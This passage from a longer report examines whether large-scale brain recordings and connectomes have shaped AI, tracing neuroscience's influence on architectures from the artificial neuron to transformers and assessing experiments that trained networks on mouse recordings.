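Recording more neurons doesn't improve every kind of analysis. Stevenson and Kording tested how well models could predict one neuron's spikes as the number of recorded neurons grew. Models that treated each neuron separately did not improve, while models that included interactions between neurons improved roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded, so going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 helped about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Musacchio notes that this pattern held for recordings that missed most of a neuron's inputs. The gains should level off once a recording includes most of those inputs.

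Large recordings have also shown that many neurons fluctuate together, so a few shared patterns can account for much of the activity that matters for behaviour. In one experiment that Urai and colleagues describe, a decoder that used only the strongest shared pattern in a higher visual area read out an animal's choices almost as well as one that used all the data. Researchers may therefore be able to extract a usable principle from the brain without recording every cell. This also weakens the argument that AI researchers need ever larger recordings.

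Some findings were surprising. In a survey of about 30,000 mouse neurons, only around 18 per cent of those in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns that vision researchers usually show. Other teams found that much of the activity in mouse visual cortex tracked the animal's movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task. Experimenters who hand-picked responsive cells would have had trouble seeing how common either effect was.

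### The International Brain Laboratory's map

Different laboratories usually record different brain regions during different tasks, which makes their results hard to combine. Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) set out a plan in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* to standardise one decision-making task for mice and coordinate recordings across the brain. Their consortium published the resulting map in September 2025.

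*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. On each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The pattern varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, it was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, so a mouse could do better by learning which side was currently favoured. The mice chose correctly 81 per cent of the time overall, and 59 per cent of the time when the pattern was invisible.

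The teams inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times, following a grid that covered 279 brain areas. They usually inserted two probes at once, so the map combines hundreds of separate sessions and does not show a whole brain at one moment. To check that their results were comparable, every laboratory also recorded from the same location in every mouse.

Information about which side the pattern was on appeared first in the visual system. The difference between left and right trials reached 70 per cent of its peak after about 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and after about 42 milliseconds in the primary visual cortex. It took 100 to 120 milliseconds to reach that level in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. In a test that held the mouse's choice and other variables constant, the activity of only 0.5 per cent of all neurons varied with the side of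 the pattern, but activity almost everywhere in the brain varied with the coming movement and the reward.

The abstract's total of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. After strict quality checks, 75,708 well-isolated neurons remained, or 108 per probe instead of 889. The choice of standard changes the count eightfold, equivalent to 22 years of growth at Stevenson and Kording's rate. Comparisons between record counts mean little unless the teams sorted spikes in similar ways.

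The map also records mostly correlations. Meshulam and colleagues point out that experimenters have sometimes silenced regions with decision-related activity and seen little change in behaviour. So AI researchers can learn from the data where and when many signals occur, but not what computation turns evidence into a choice.

### What recordings still miss

*The brain activity map* (Yuste, 2013) called for a large international project to image "the full record of neural activity across complete neural circuits". No one has done this for a whole brain. In larval zebrafish, calcium imaging covers about 80 per cent of neurons but is too slow to detect most spikes. Voltage imaging covers a quarter to a third of the neurons. In the roundworm, the best recordings include about half of the 300 neurons.

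Mouse recordings are much further from covering the whole brain. A million neurons is about 1.4 per cent of the mouse's 70 million. Getting from 1,000 neurons to all 70 million would take 16 doublings, or 119 years at the 2011 rate. Getting there from a million neurons, doubling every two years, would take only 12. But light scattering prevents microscopes from imaging deeper parts of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record every mouse neuron at a useful speed.

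Recording from animals that move freely is harder still. A microscope weighing under three grams lets a mouse walk around, but captures only about 1,000 neurons at once. Larval zebrafish swim in bursts of up to 10 centimetres a second, so some experimenters move the chamber to keep the fish under the microscope. This makes the fish swim more slowly and less often. Most large datasets therefore come from animals doing simple tasks with their heads held still.

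The recordings are also short. The MICrONS team filmed its mouse for almost 19 hours over six days, about a thousandth of a two-year life. This limits the use of such recordings as training data for AI, because recording many neurons can't make up for situations the animal never encountered.

Chemical signals are the least well measured. In mice, researchers can use sensors to detect dopamine, serotonin, a few other neuromodulators and about seven neuropeptides. Chemists have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides. In roundworms, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that one would not predict from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside synapses. A recording of electrical activity alone would show the effects of these chemical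 signals but not their source.

### Recordings in people

Human recordings with single-neuron resolution come from clinical settings and cover very small volumes of brain. In experimental treatments, surgeons have implanted electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and software translates the recorded activity into commands for a cursor or a robot arm. Researchers have also used Neuropixels probes in people, according to Chang and colleagues.

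Controlling a cursor requires recording only a small sample of neurons. Capturing what someone knows or values would probably require far more, and even an implant that recorded 1,000 neurons would cover only one in every 86 million in the brain. For now, researchers who hope to align AI using human brain data therefore have to choose between detailed recordings of a tiny region and blurry scans of the whole brain.

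## Where the main AI architectures came from

Most of the instruments that map whole brains or record thousands of neurons at once are less than twenty years old. The neuroscience usually credited with shaping AI is much older: a 1943 model of the nerve cell, recordings from single neurons in cats, and experiments on how animals learn from rewards. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a 2023 article by Zador and 26 co-authors, calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI but acknowledges that the guidance AI researchers take from it often rests on decades-old findings.

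### The artificial neuron

In a 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts described a unit that adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, a threshold of 2 gives the logical operation AND, and a threshold of 1 gives OR. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt gave such units weights that changed in response to errors, so the units could learn. The 1943 paper also influenced ordinary computers. It was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 outline of the modern digital computer, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

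The neuroscience came before the model, but the model needed only a few textbook facts about nerve cells, such as that a cell fires fully or not at all and that some inputs excite it while others inhibit it.

Backpropagation, the method that trains today's networks, has a different origin. It uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error in a network's output. Hassabis et al. point out that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first appreciated what the method meant for understanding intelligence, in the 1980s. But they had not found the algorithm in a brain, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains do anything similar.

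### Convolutional networks

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the cats patterns of light. In 1959 they reported "simple cells", each of which responded to light in one small part of the visual field and was often inhibited by light just beside it. Their later papers described "complex cells", which keep responding when a pattern shifts slightly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds of cell into the Neocognitron, a network in which layers of feature detectors alternate with layers that pool the detectors' outputs. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. These networks, now called convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision after 2012.

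The key idea in convolutional networks is to use the same detector everywhere in the image. Suppose a layer has one detector for each pixel of a 100 × 100 image, and each detector looks at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. If every detector had its own weights, the layer would need 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 weights. If all the detectors share the same weights, the layer needs only 25, and it can recognise a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one corner.

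Gershman argues that this trick contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel found. The simple cells they described in 1959 were not shifted copies of one another. Their receptive fields (the areas of the visual field that affect a cell) ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and many were lopsided in different ways. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, and nine to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also found that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima's design ignored all this variation, which made the networks much easier to train.

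Gershman's point is correct, but Fukushima still took the local detectors, the pooling and the stack of layers from the recordings, and engineers supplied the simplification that made them practical. Engineers could plausibly have found the design without the cat experiments. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* lists signal processing among the other influences on these networks, and engineers in that field had long slid one filter across a whole signal. Historically, though, the design came from research on the visual cortex. It is still the best example of a specific finding about the brain leading to a major AI architecture, and that finding came from recording one neuron at a time.

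### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, without showing it the right answers. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the system has to work out which earlier events deserve the credit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by comparing successive predictions. At each step it calculates an error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

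*V*(*s*) is the reward the system predicts from the current situation *s* onwards, *r* is the reward it receives on the next step, and *V*(*s*′) is its prediction for the situation it then reaches. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves *V*(*s*) part of the way towards the better estimate by adding *αδ*, where *α* is the learning rate.

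Suppose an animal hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets one drop of juice. Let *γ* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.5, and start with all values at zero:

| Trial | *δ* when the light appears | New value of the tone | *δ* when the juice arrives | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

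On the second trial, for example, the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The tone gains value because it predicts the light, although juice never directly follows the tone. Once the animal has learned the sequence, it expects the juice, so the error is zero. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz found almost this pattern in monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, the burst moved to the cue that predicted the juice, and the neurons fell briefly silent if the juice failed to come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with the TD error.

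Sutton had published the temporal-difference algorithm about nine years earlier, in 1988, after a decade of work with Barto. The dopamine recordings therefore could not have inspired it.

The case for animal psychology's influence is stronger. Hassabis et al. stress second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to value one signal because it predicts another, as with the tone above. Sutton and Barto discussed this effect in 1981, and earlier models could not easily explain it.

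Gershman replies by comparing two of Sutton and Barto's publications, a 1981 paper and a 1990 book chapter. Both covered largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning. He argues that if the experiments had pointed clearly to the algorithm, Sutton and Barto would have found it by 1981. In between, they clarified the engineering problem. This shows that the behavioural data were not enough to produce the algorithm, though they may still have been necessary, since Sutton and Barto kept returning to animals for problems to solve.

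A later development of TD learning clearly went from AI to neuroscience. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward to expect. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind, the AI company that Hassabis co-founded, showed that agents learned video games better if they predicted the whole distribution of possible rewards, a method called distributional reinforcement learning.

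One way to do this is to keep many predictors that differ in how strongly they respond to rewards above and below their predictions. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor that learns equally fast from both outcomes settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles at 7.5, where the upward change, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the downward change, 7.5 − 0. One that learns three times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would then be higher than two of the predictions and lower than the third.

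In 2020 Dabney and several neuroscientists looked in recordings from mice for signs of distributional reinforcement learning, an AI method that predicts the range of possible rewards rather than only the average. They found that the same medium-sized reward made some dopamine neurons fire more than usual and others less, as the algorithm implied. The work gave neuroscientists a new hypothesis about dopamine and AI researchers some reassurance about a method they already had.

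### Replay and protected synapses

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, an agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen pixels. It stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Mixing old and new experiences prevents this.

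Hassabis et al. write that experience replay was "directly inspired" by a 1995 theory of memory. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores single events quickly, then replays them during sleep and rest so that the cortex can absorb them slowly. Neuroscientists have observed such replay in sleeping rats, whose hippocampal activity repeats patterns from an earlier run through a maze.

This account looks incomplete, because the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay, under that name, in 1992. DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind when they used replay, since some of them studied that brain region, but they could have taken the technique from the AI literature. Hassabis et al. also note that the 1995 theory of the brain began as an answer to a problem with artificial networks, which forget old tasks when they learn new ones. The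 theory then gave AI researchers another reason to use replay.

Another method from DeepMind has a better claim to come from recent measurements. Microscopists had filmed synapses in living mice and found that learning enlarges some of the small spines on which synapses sit. These spines can persist for months, and when experimenters erased them, the mice forgot the task. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for an old task. When the network learns a new task, it minimises

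*L*(*θ*) = *L*_new(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

where *L*_new is the error on the new task, *θ*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F*ᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. The second term works like a set of springs that hold important weights near their old values.

In this case, a specific finding about living synapses went into an algorithm within a few years. The finding supplied only the idea of protecting some connections more than others, and the measure of each connection's importance came from statistics. The method has not solved the loss of earlier knowledge during further training, which Zador and colleagues still listed among the main weaknesses of AI in 2026.

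### Attention and the transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its central operation compares every word in a text with every other word. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then calculates

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of a key. The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. In "the cat drank because it was thirsty", the query for "it" might match the key for "cat" most closely, so the network's representation of "it" would take most of its new content from "cat".

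Neuroscientists use "attention" for the brain's ability to concentrate on some inputs at the expense of others. Hassabis et al. describe networks from the early 2010s that imitated attention in primate vision by processing an image in a series of glimpses. Transformers have a weaker link to neuroscience. Their form of attention comes from a translation system that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published in 2014. Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, in which his gaze moved back and forth between two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention".

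A standard transformer scores all pairs of words, so a text of 1,000 words requires about a million comparisons. It does not allocate its processing resources selectively, although Zador and colleagues argue that transformers draw on the principle that the brain must do so.

The design also differs from the brain in more basic ways. The Transmitter points out that transformers lack the recurrent connections, or feedback loops, that brains use to keep track of time. Engineers instead label each word with its position. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by connection weights, which synapses can plausibly do. But transformer attention multiplies one set of activities by another, and it is hard to see how neurons would do that. In 2023 *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* called attention-based networks only "loosely inspired" by the brain, and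 even that may overstate the connection.

### Which way the ideas flowed

Gershman doubts that anyone can extract a computational principle just by looking at brain data. He argues that researchers have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, and that their theories have usually come from outside biology. Neuroscientists drew their models of efficient coding from Shannon's information theory, for example, and models of memory from statistical mechanics. Gershman accepts the common reply that inspiration has to be loose because nobody could transfer every detail, but he asks how anyone would choose which details to transfer without already having a theory of what those details do.

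He suggests that AI researchers look instead for cases where AI and neuroscience converge, as they did with TD learning and dopamine. Hassabis et al. also recommend this, and add that such convergence can show which underperforming methods deserve more effort. They disagree with him about whether to look to the brain for new designs. They argue that because the space of possible intelligent machines is vast and good designs in it are rare, it makes sense to study the only working example of human-level intelligence.

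The history supports Gershman for the period since about 1980. The artificial neuron and the convolutional network went from neuroscience to AI. After that, TD learning and its distributional version went from AI to neuroscience, replay went in both directions, and transformers arose mostly within AI. But these cases shouldn't count equally, because the artificial neuron matters more than all the others, since every network here uses a version of it.

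Zador and colleagues make too strong a claim for neuroscience when they say that each of their examples was a specific insight from a specific neuroscience finding, because TD learning does not fit that description. Stories of inspiration are also easy to tell afterwards. There are at least three for dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis et al. trace it to the randomness of neural firing, and The Transmitter compares it to the failure of synapses. The 2014 paper that described the method in full cited a theory about why sexual reproduction evolved.

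If Gershman is right that theory comes first, larger recordings will not by themselves yield new architectures. His argument applies less to brain-derived AI, which doesn't depend on such a theory. It is also compatible with using biology as a guide to saving energy. Gershman says he advised the directors of a new institute for natural and artificial intelligence at Harvard to limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but they did not take the advice.

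### Grid cells in trained networks

Some of the most publicised recent evidence for a deep link between brains and AI concerns navigation. In 2005 neuroscientists in Norway reported grid cells in rats. Each grid cell fires when the rat is at any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor. The cells form groups called modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

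This way of representing position needs few cells. In a corridor with 12 positions, an animal would need 12 cells if each cell represented one position. With one module that repeats every three positions and another that repeats every four, it needs only seven, because each position activates a different combination of cells. A step forward moves the activity in each module to the next cell, so the system is well suited to path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements.

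In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues reported that similar units had appeared in a network at DeepMind. They trained the network to work out its location from signals about its speed and direction, without specifying that it should form grids. They then built it into an agent that explored virtual mazes. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reported that the agent with grid units far outperformed agents without them, and took a shortcut through a door that had previously been closed. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) described another network with grid-like units, though many of its lattices were square.

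These results seemed to show that any network that learned path integration would rediscover the brain's solution. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network had to follow a simulated path in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and counted as successful if its average error was under 10 centimetres. The researchers varied the type of network, the training method and, most importantly, the form in which the network reported its position.

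Nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent developed anything like grid cells, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). That 10 per cent included networks with even one grid-like unit. Grids appeared when each output unit had a patch of excitation with a ring of inhibition around it, but only with particular settings. They did not appear when the networks output ordinary coordinates, or when each output unit responded to one smooth patch of the arena.

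Real place cells, the hippocampal neurons that these outputs were meant to imitate, have no such ring. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the width of the output patches determined the grid's spacing, so the networks had not predicted the spacing found in brains. In one series of papers, the published code used a different output formula from the one in the text. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula in the text, the grids did not appear.

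Other researchers published a rebuttal, which led to more rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and don't fully side with either camp. They don't think the need for fine-tuning rules the models out, since evolution could have tuned the brain too. They consider the unrealistic outputs a more serious problem, and cite concerns that the DeepMind units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They conclude that networks reliably develop grid cells if they have to track position, represent it accurately and keep their activity low and never negative. But the standard trained networks seem to track position with a different set of cells, whose activity forms stripes, and can do so without the grid cells.

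This debate has been productive for neuroscience, but the important result for AI is that almost 90 per cent of the networks learned path integration, most of them without grids. The DeepMind agent's advantage may therefore have come from a good signal of its position, whatever pattern its units formed. Grid cells are also weak evidence that trained networks discover brain-like solutions unprompted, because researchers already knew what to look for. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is less powerful than prediction, since networks have so many adjustable parameters that it is not surprising when they reproduce a known result.

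### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a small network from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, attracted millions of views online as a brain-inspired rival to large language models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which has 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent.

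The design draws on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones. It has a fast module, L, for detailed computation and a slow module, H, for planning. L updates its state *z*_L at every step, and H updates *z*_H only once every *T* steps:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*) at every step
*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L) every *T* steps

where *x* is the puzzle. Wang and colleagues compare these timescales to slow and fast brain waves, but say in a footnote that the modules don't correspond to particular frequencies. Both modules consist of standard transformer blocks. An outer loop feeds the result back through the whole system, which can refine its answer several times before a learned signal tells it to stop.

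*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested which parts of the model contributed to its performance. HRM scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for a model of its size, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

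The outer loop made a much bigger difference. One round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Training only on the evaluation puzzles, without their test answers, still gave 31 per cent, so the model was mostly fitting rules to those puzzles and not learning to reason in general.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes most of the gains to recurrence rather than the hierarchy, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) leaves the split between the modules out of its analysis for the same reason. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a successor called the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, using a single network with only 7 million parameters.

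Recurrence is also a feature of the brain, and Wang and colleagues list it among their three principles, but AI researchers had already used recurrent networks for decades. ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined a refinement loop with a learned stopping signal. The two-speed hierarchy was the more distinctive idea from neuroscience, and it contributed little.

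Wang and colleagues also compared their trained model with the mouse cortex, using a published analysis of the International Brain Laboratory's recordings. They calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many independent patterns a group of units uses:

PR = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ²

The *λ*ᵢ are the amounts of variation along each independent direction of activity. If activity varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it varies in only one, the ratio is 1. The slow module scored about 90 and the fast one about 30. The slow module's score was 2.98 times the fast one's, compared with 2.25 times between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. The two modules did not differ in this way in an untrained copy of the model. Wang and colleagues call the result a close match to the mouse cortex, though their figure is about a third higher, and they acknowledge that the evidence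 is correlational. The paper includes a large recording dataset only as a comparison made after the model was built.

### Connectomes, large recordings and frontier models

The core design of today's leading AI models is too old to have been influenced much by the new instruments for measuring brains. Google published that design, the transformer, in 2017, the same year that Neuropixels probes appeared and seven years before the first connectome of an adult fly's brain. Companies have since changed the design, and they disclose too little about their models to rule out some influence from brain data.

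In the opening of their 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues list neuroscience's contributions to AI. None involves a connectome or a large recording, although advocates of neuroscience would have every reason to publicise such an example. They present the fly connectome and Neuropixels as reasons to expect more specific insights in future. Some researchers doubt that copying the brain's wiring would help. *Mind versus machine* reports a warning from Fakhar and Astle that duplicating the brain's connectivity "risks copying its irrelevant compromises", such as sacrifices in performance that save energy.

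The table shows the strongest influence on AI that the evidence supports in each case. The levels, from weakest to strongest, are a general idea, a specific finding and a dataset. No case reaches the dataset level.

| Case | Main dates | Direction | Influence of neuroscience on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943, 1958 | Neuroscience to AI | General idea, very important |
| Convolutional networks | 1959, 1980, 1989 | Neuroscience to AI | Specific finding, heavily simplified |
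| Temporal-difference learning | 1981, 1988, 1997 | Animal psychology to AI, then AI to neuroscience | General idea from behaviour, nothing from dopamine recordings |
| Experience replay | 1992, 1995, 2015 | Both ways | General idea at most |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2009–2015, 2017 | Neuroscience to AI | Specific finding, limited effect |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | 2017, 2020 | AI to neuroscience | None, later support from recordings |
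| Attention and transformers | 2014, 2017 | Mostly within AI | General idea at most |
| Grid-like units | 2005, 2018, 2022 | Mostly AI to neuroscience | No clear benefit from the grid pattern |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 2025 | Neuroscience to AI | General idea, with little gain from the hierarchy |

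## Training networks on brain recordings

Researchers can also use brain recordings as an extra training target, so that a network learns its usual task and also learns to respond to images, sounds or text somewhat as a brain does. In controlled experiments, this usually helps a little. But when researchers have also tried cheaper sources of similar information, the best of them has usually worked about as well.

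### MICrONS

In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a $100 million programme called MICrONS. IARPA's web page *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* described the aim as to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". It listed three skills in which machines should approach human ability: recognising a new kind of object after one example, sorting unlabelled data into sensible groups, and picking out the objects in a cluttered scene.

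Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, explained the reasoning in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016). Turning a theory of the brain into working code involves millions of choices, and engineers mostly guess at them. Vogelstein hoped that measuring the brain's settings would leave only a few options to try. Intelligence analysts could then give a machine a single picture, or the record of a single cyber attack, and have it recognise similar cases. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the programme, was enthusiastic about the data but thought transferring it to artificial networks was "a little more far out".

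IARPA hired three teams to record activity in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex and map its wiring. The team from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton produced the main dataset, which pairs recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a wiring map of the same tissue.

The results for AI fell well short of the goals. IARPA's *MICrONS*, a fact sheet from January 2022, reports a proof of concept from mid-2019 in which an algorithm based partly on neuroscience beat the best existing methods, but it does not name the algorithm or the test. By the end of the program, the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms with "improved robustness to noise" on difficult visual scenes. This is useful, but the fact sheet reports no human-like learning from a few examples, which had been the main promise.

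The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which later helped to fund the work, was more positive. In *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* (2025), John Ngai, director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, recalled the question behind MICrONS, which was whether learning how the brain learns could improve AI. He wrote that the answer was now "closer to 'yes'". However, the discoveries he listed were about the brain, such as wiring patterns specific to certain cell types. He expected the benefit to AI to come later, writing that the work "will likely also inform AI models". He therefore added no evidence of better AI to what IARPA had reported three years earlier.

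### Neural regularisation with mouse recordings

IARPA also funded the best-known experiment in neural regularisation, reported in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). Random speckle that hardly bothers a person can ruin an image-recognition network's accuracy. So can an adversarial image, which someone has altered very slightly to make the network misclassify it. Animals cope with such disturbances much better, so the team tried to make a network more robust by making its internal representations more like a mouse's.

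The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each while filming about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. They showed 100 of the photographs ten times each to measure how reliably each neuron responded. They showed the rest only once, so the responses to those were very noisy. Some of the variation in responses came from the mice's running and eye movements, which also affect V1 neurons.

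To remove the noise, Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image and the mouse's pupil and running speed, then used these predictions in place of the recordings. They checked the result against an average over many showings for the photographs that were repeated. Similarities between images calculated from the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with that average, compared with 0.39 for those calculated from single showings.

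The next step was to work out which images looked alike to the mouse. Let *r*ᵢ be the list of all the neurons' predicted responses to image *i*, with reliable neurons given more weight, and let *r̄* be the average list over all images. The similarity of images *i* and *j* is

*S*ᵢⱼ = *e*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ,  where *e*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / |*r*ᵢ − *r̄*|

The value is 1 if both images produce the same pattern of activity, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if the responses of two neurons, after subtracting the average, are (3, 4) to one image and (4, 3) to another, the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Li and colleagues calculated this similarity for every pair among 5,000 images, about 12 million pairs, and averaged the results over eight recording sessions.

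They then trained a standard vision network to sort small photographs into ten categories. In addition to the usual classification error, *L*_task, the loss included a penalty for each pair of images from the mouse experiment:

*L* = *L*_task + *α* [arctanh(*S*ᵢⱼ^network) − arctanh(*S*ᵢⱼ^mouse)]²

*S*^network is the similarity of the two images inside the network, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the penalty for a mismatch between 0.9 and 0.8 is about 14 times the penalty for one between 0.1 and 0. The penalty applies only when the network treats a pair of images as more or less alike than the mouse's V1 does, so no unit in the network has to imitate a particular neuron.

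The regularised network correctly classified about 50 per cent of the noisiest test images, compared with about 20 per cent for the same network without the penalty. Its accuracy on clean images fell slightly. The team also tried two other targets: a scrambled version of the mouse similarities, and similarities from a layer of another vision network that is thought to resemble V1. Both helped, but less than the mouse data. Similarities from the raw recordings, without the predictive model, did not give the same boost.

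For adversarial images, the researchers measured the smallest change that would fool each network, so higher numbers in the table mean the network was harder to fool.

| Target of the penalty | Largest change to any one pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Other vision network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Scrambled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

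By the first measure, the mouse data made the network 36 per cent harder to fool, but the scrambled data alone gave more than half of that gain. The standard defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, raised the figure to 0.029, more than eight times the figure reached with the mouse data. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training works much less well against kinds of alteration that the training did not include, while their method is not tailored to any one kind.

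The method used only recordings of activity, not the wiring map that took up much of the programme's effort. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know which aspect of the mouse's representations made the network more robust. They called this the most important question, because engineers who knew the answer might be able to use the principle without recording from brains.

### The pixel-similarity control

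*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) later found a likely answer. It compared the mouse similarities with how closely the pixels of two images matched, and found a correlation of 0.83. V1 mostly responds to simple features such as edges and bars, so two images with similar patterns of light and dark tend to produce similar activity there.

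Attias and colleagues then repeated the 2019 experiment with pixel similarities in place of the mouse data. This made the network somewhat more robust to random noise and to one type of adversarial attack, but not to another. They got better results by simplifying the target further. They set it to almost 1 if the pixel similarity of two images was above 0.8, almost −1 if it was below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. This trains the network to treat nearly identical images as the same and most other pairs as unrelated. A noisy photograph is nearly identical to the clean one, so it makes sense that this helped.

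With these targets, the network matched the mouse-regularised one on random noise and on a strong adversarial attack. Both networks also failed against the SimBA attack. The pixel-trained network relied less on fine detail, as did networks that some of the original team regularised with neural data in a 2023 follow-up. The pixel method requires no animal experiments, and as few as 100 images gave a meaningful improvement.

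So the benefits that Li and colleagues measured probably did not depend on anything special to brains. The mouse data worked because they contained information that was already in the images. Scrambling the mouse similarities can show that the content of the data matters, but not that it had to come from a brain, because scrambling also destroys the information available from the pixels.

Neuroscience still deserves some credit. Attias and colleagues found their method by studying the mouse experiment, and plain pixel similarities worked less well until the team added the thresholds. But AI researchers already had much of what they needed. By 2016, Patrick McClure and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had trained one artificial network to match the similarities inside another.

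### Monkey neurons and human EEG

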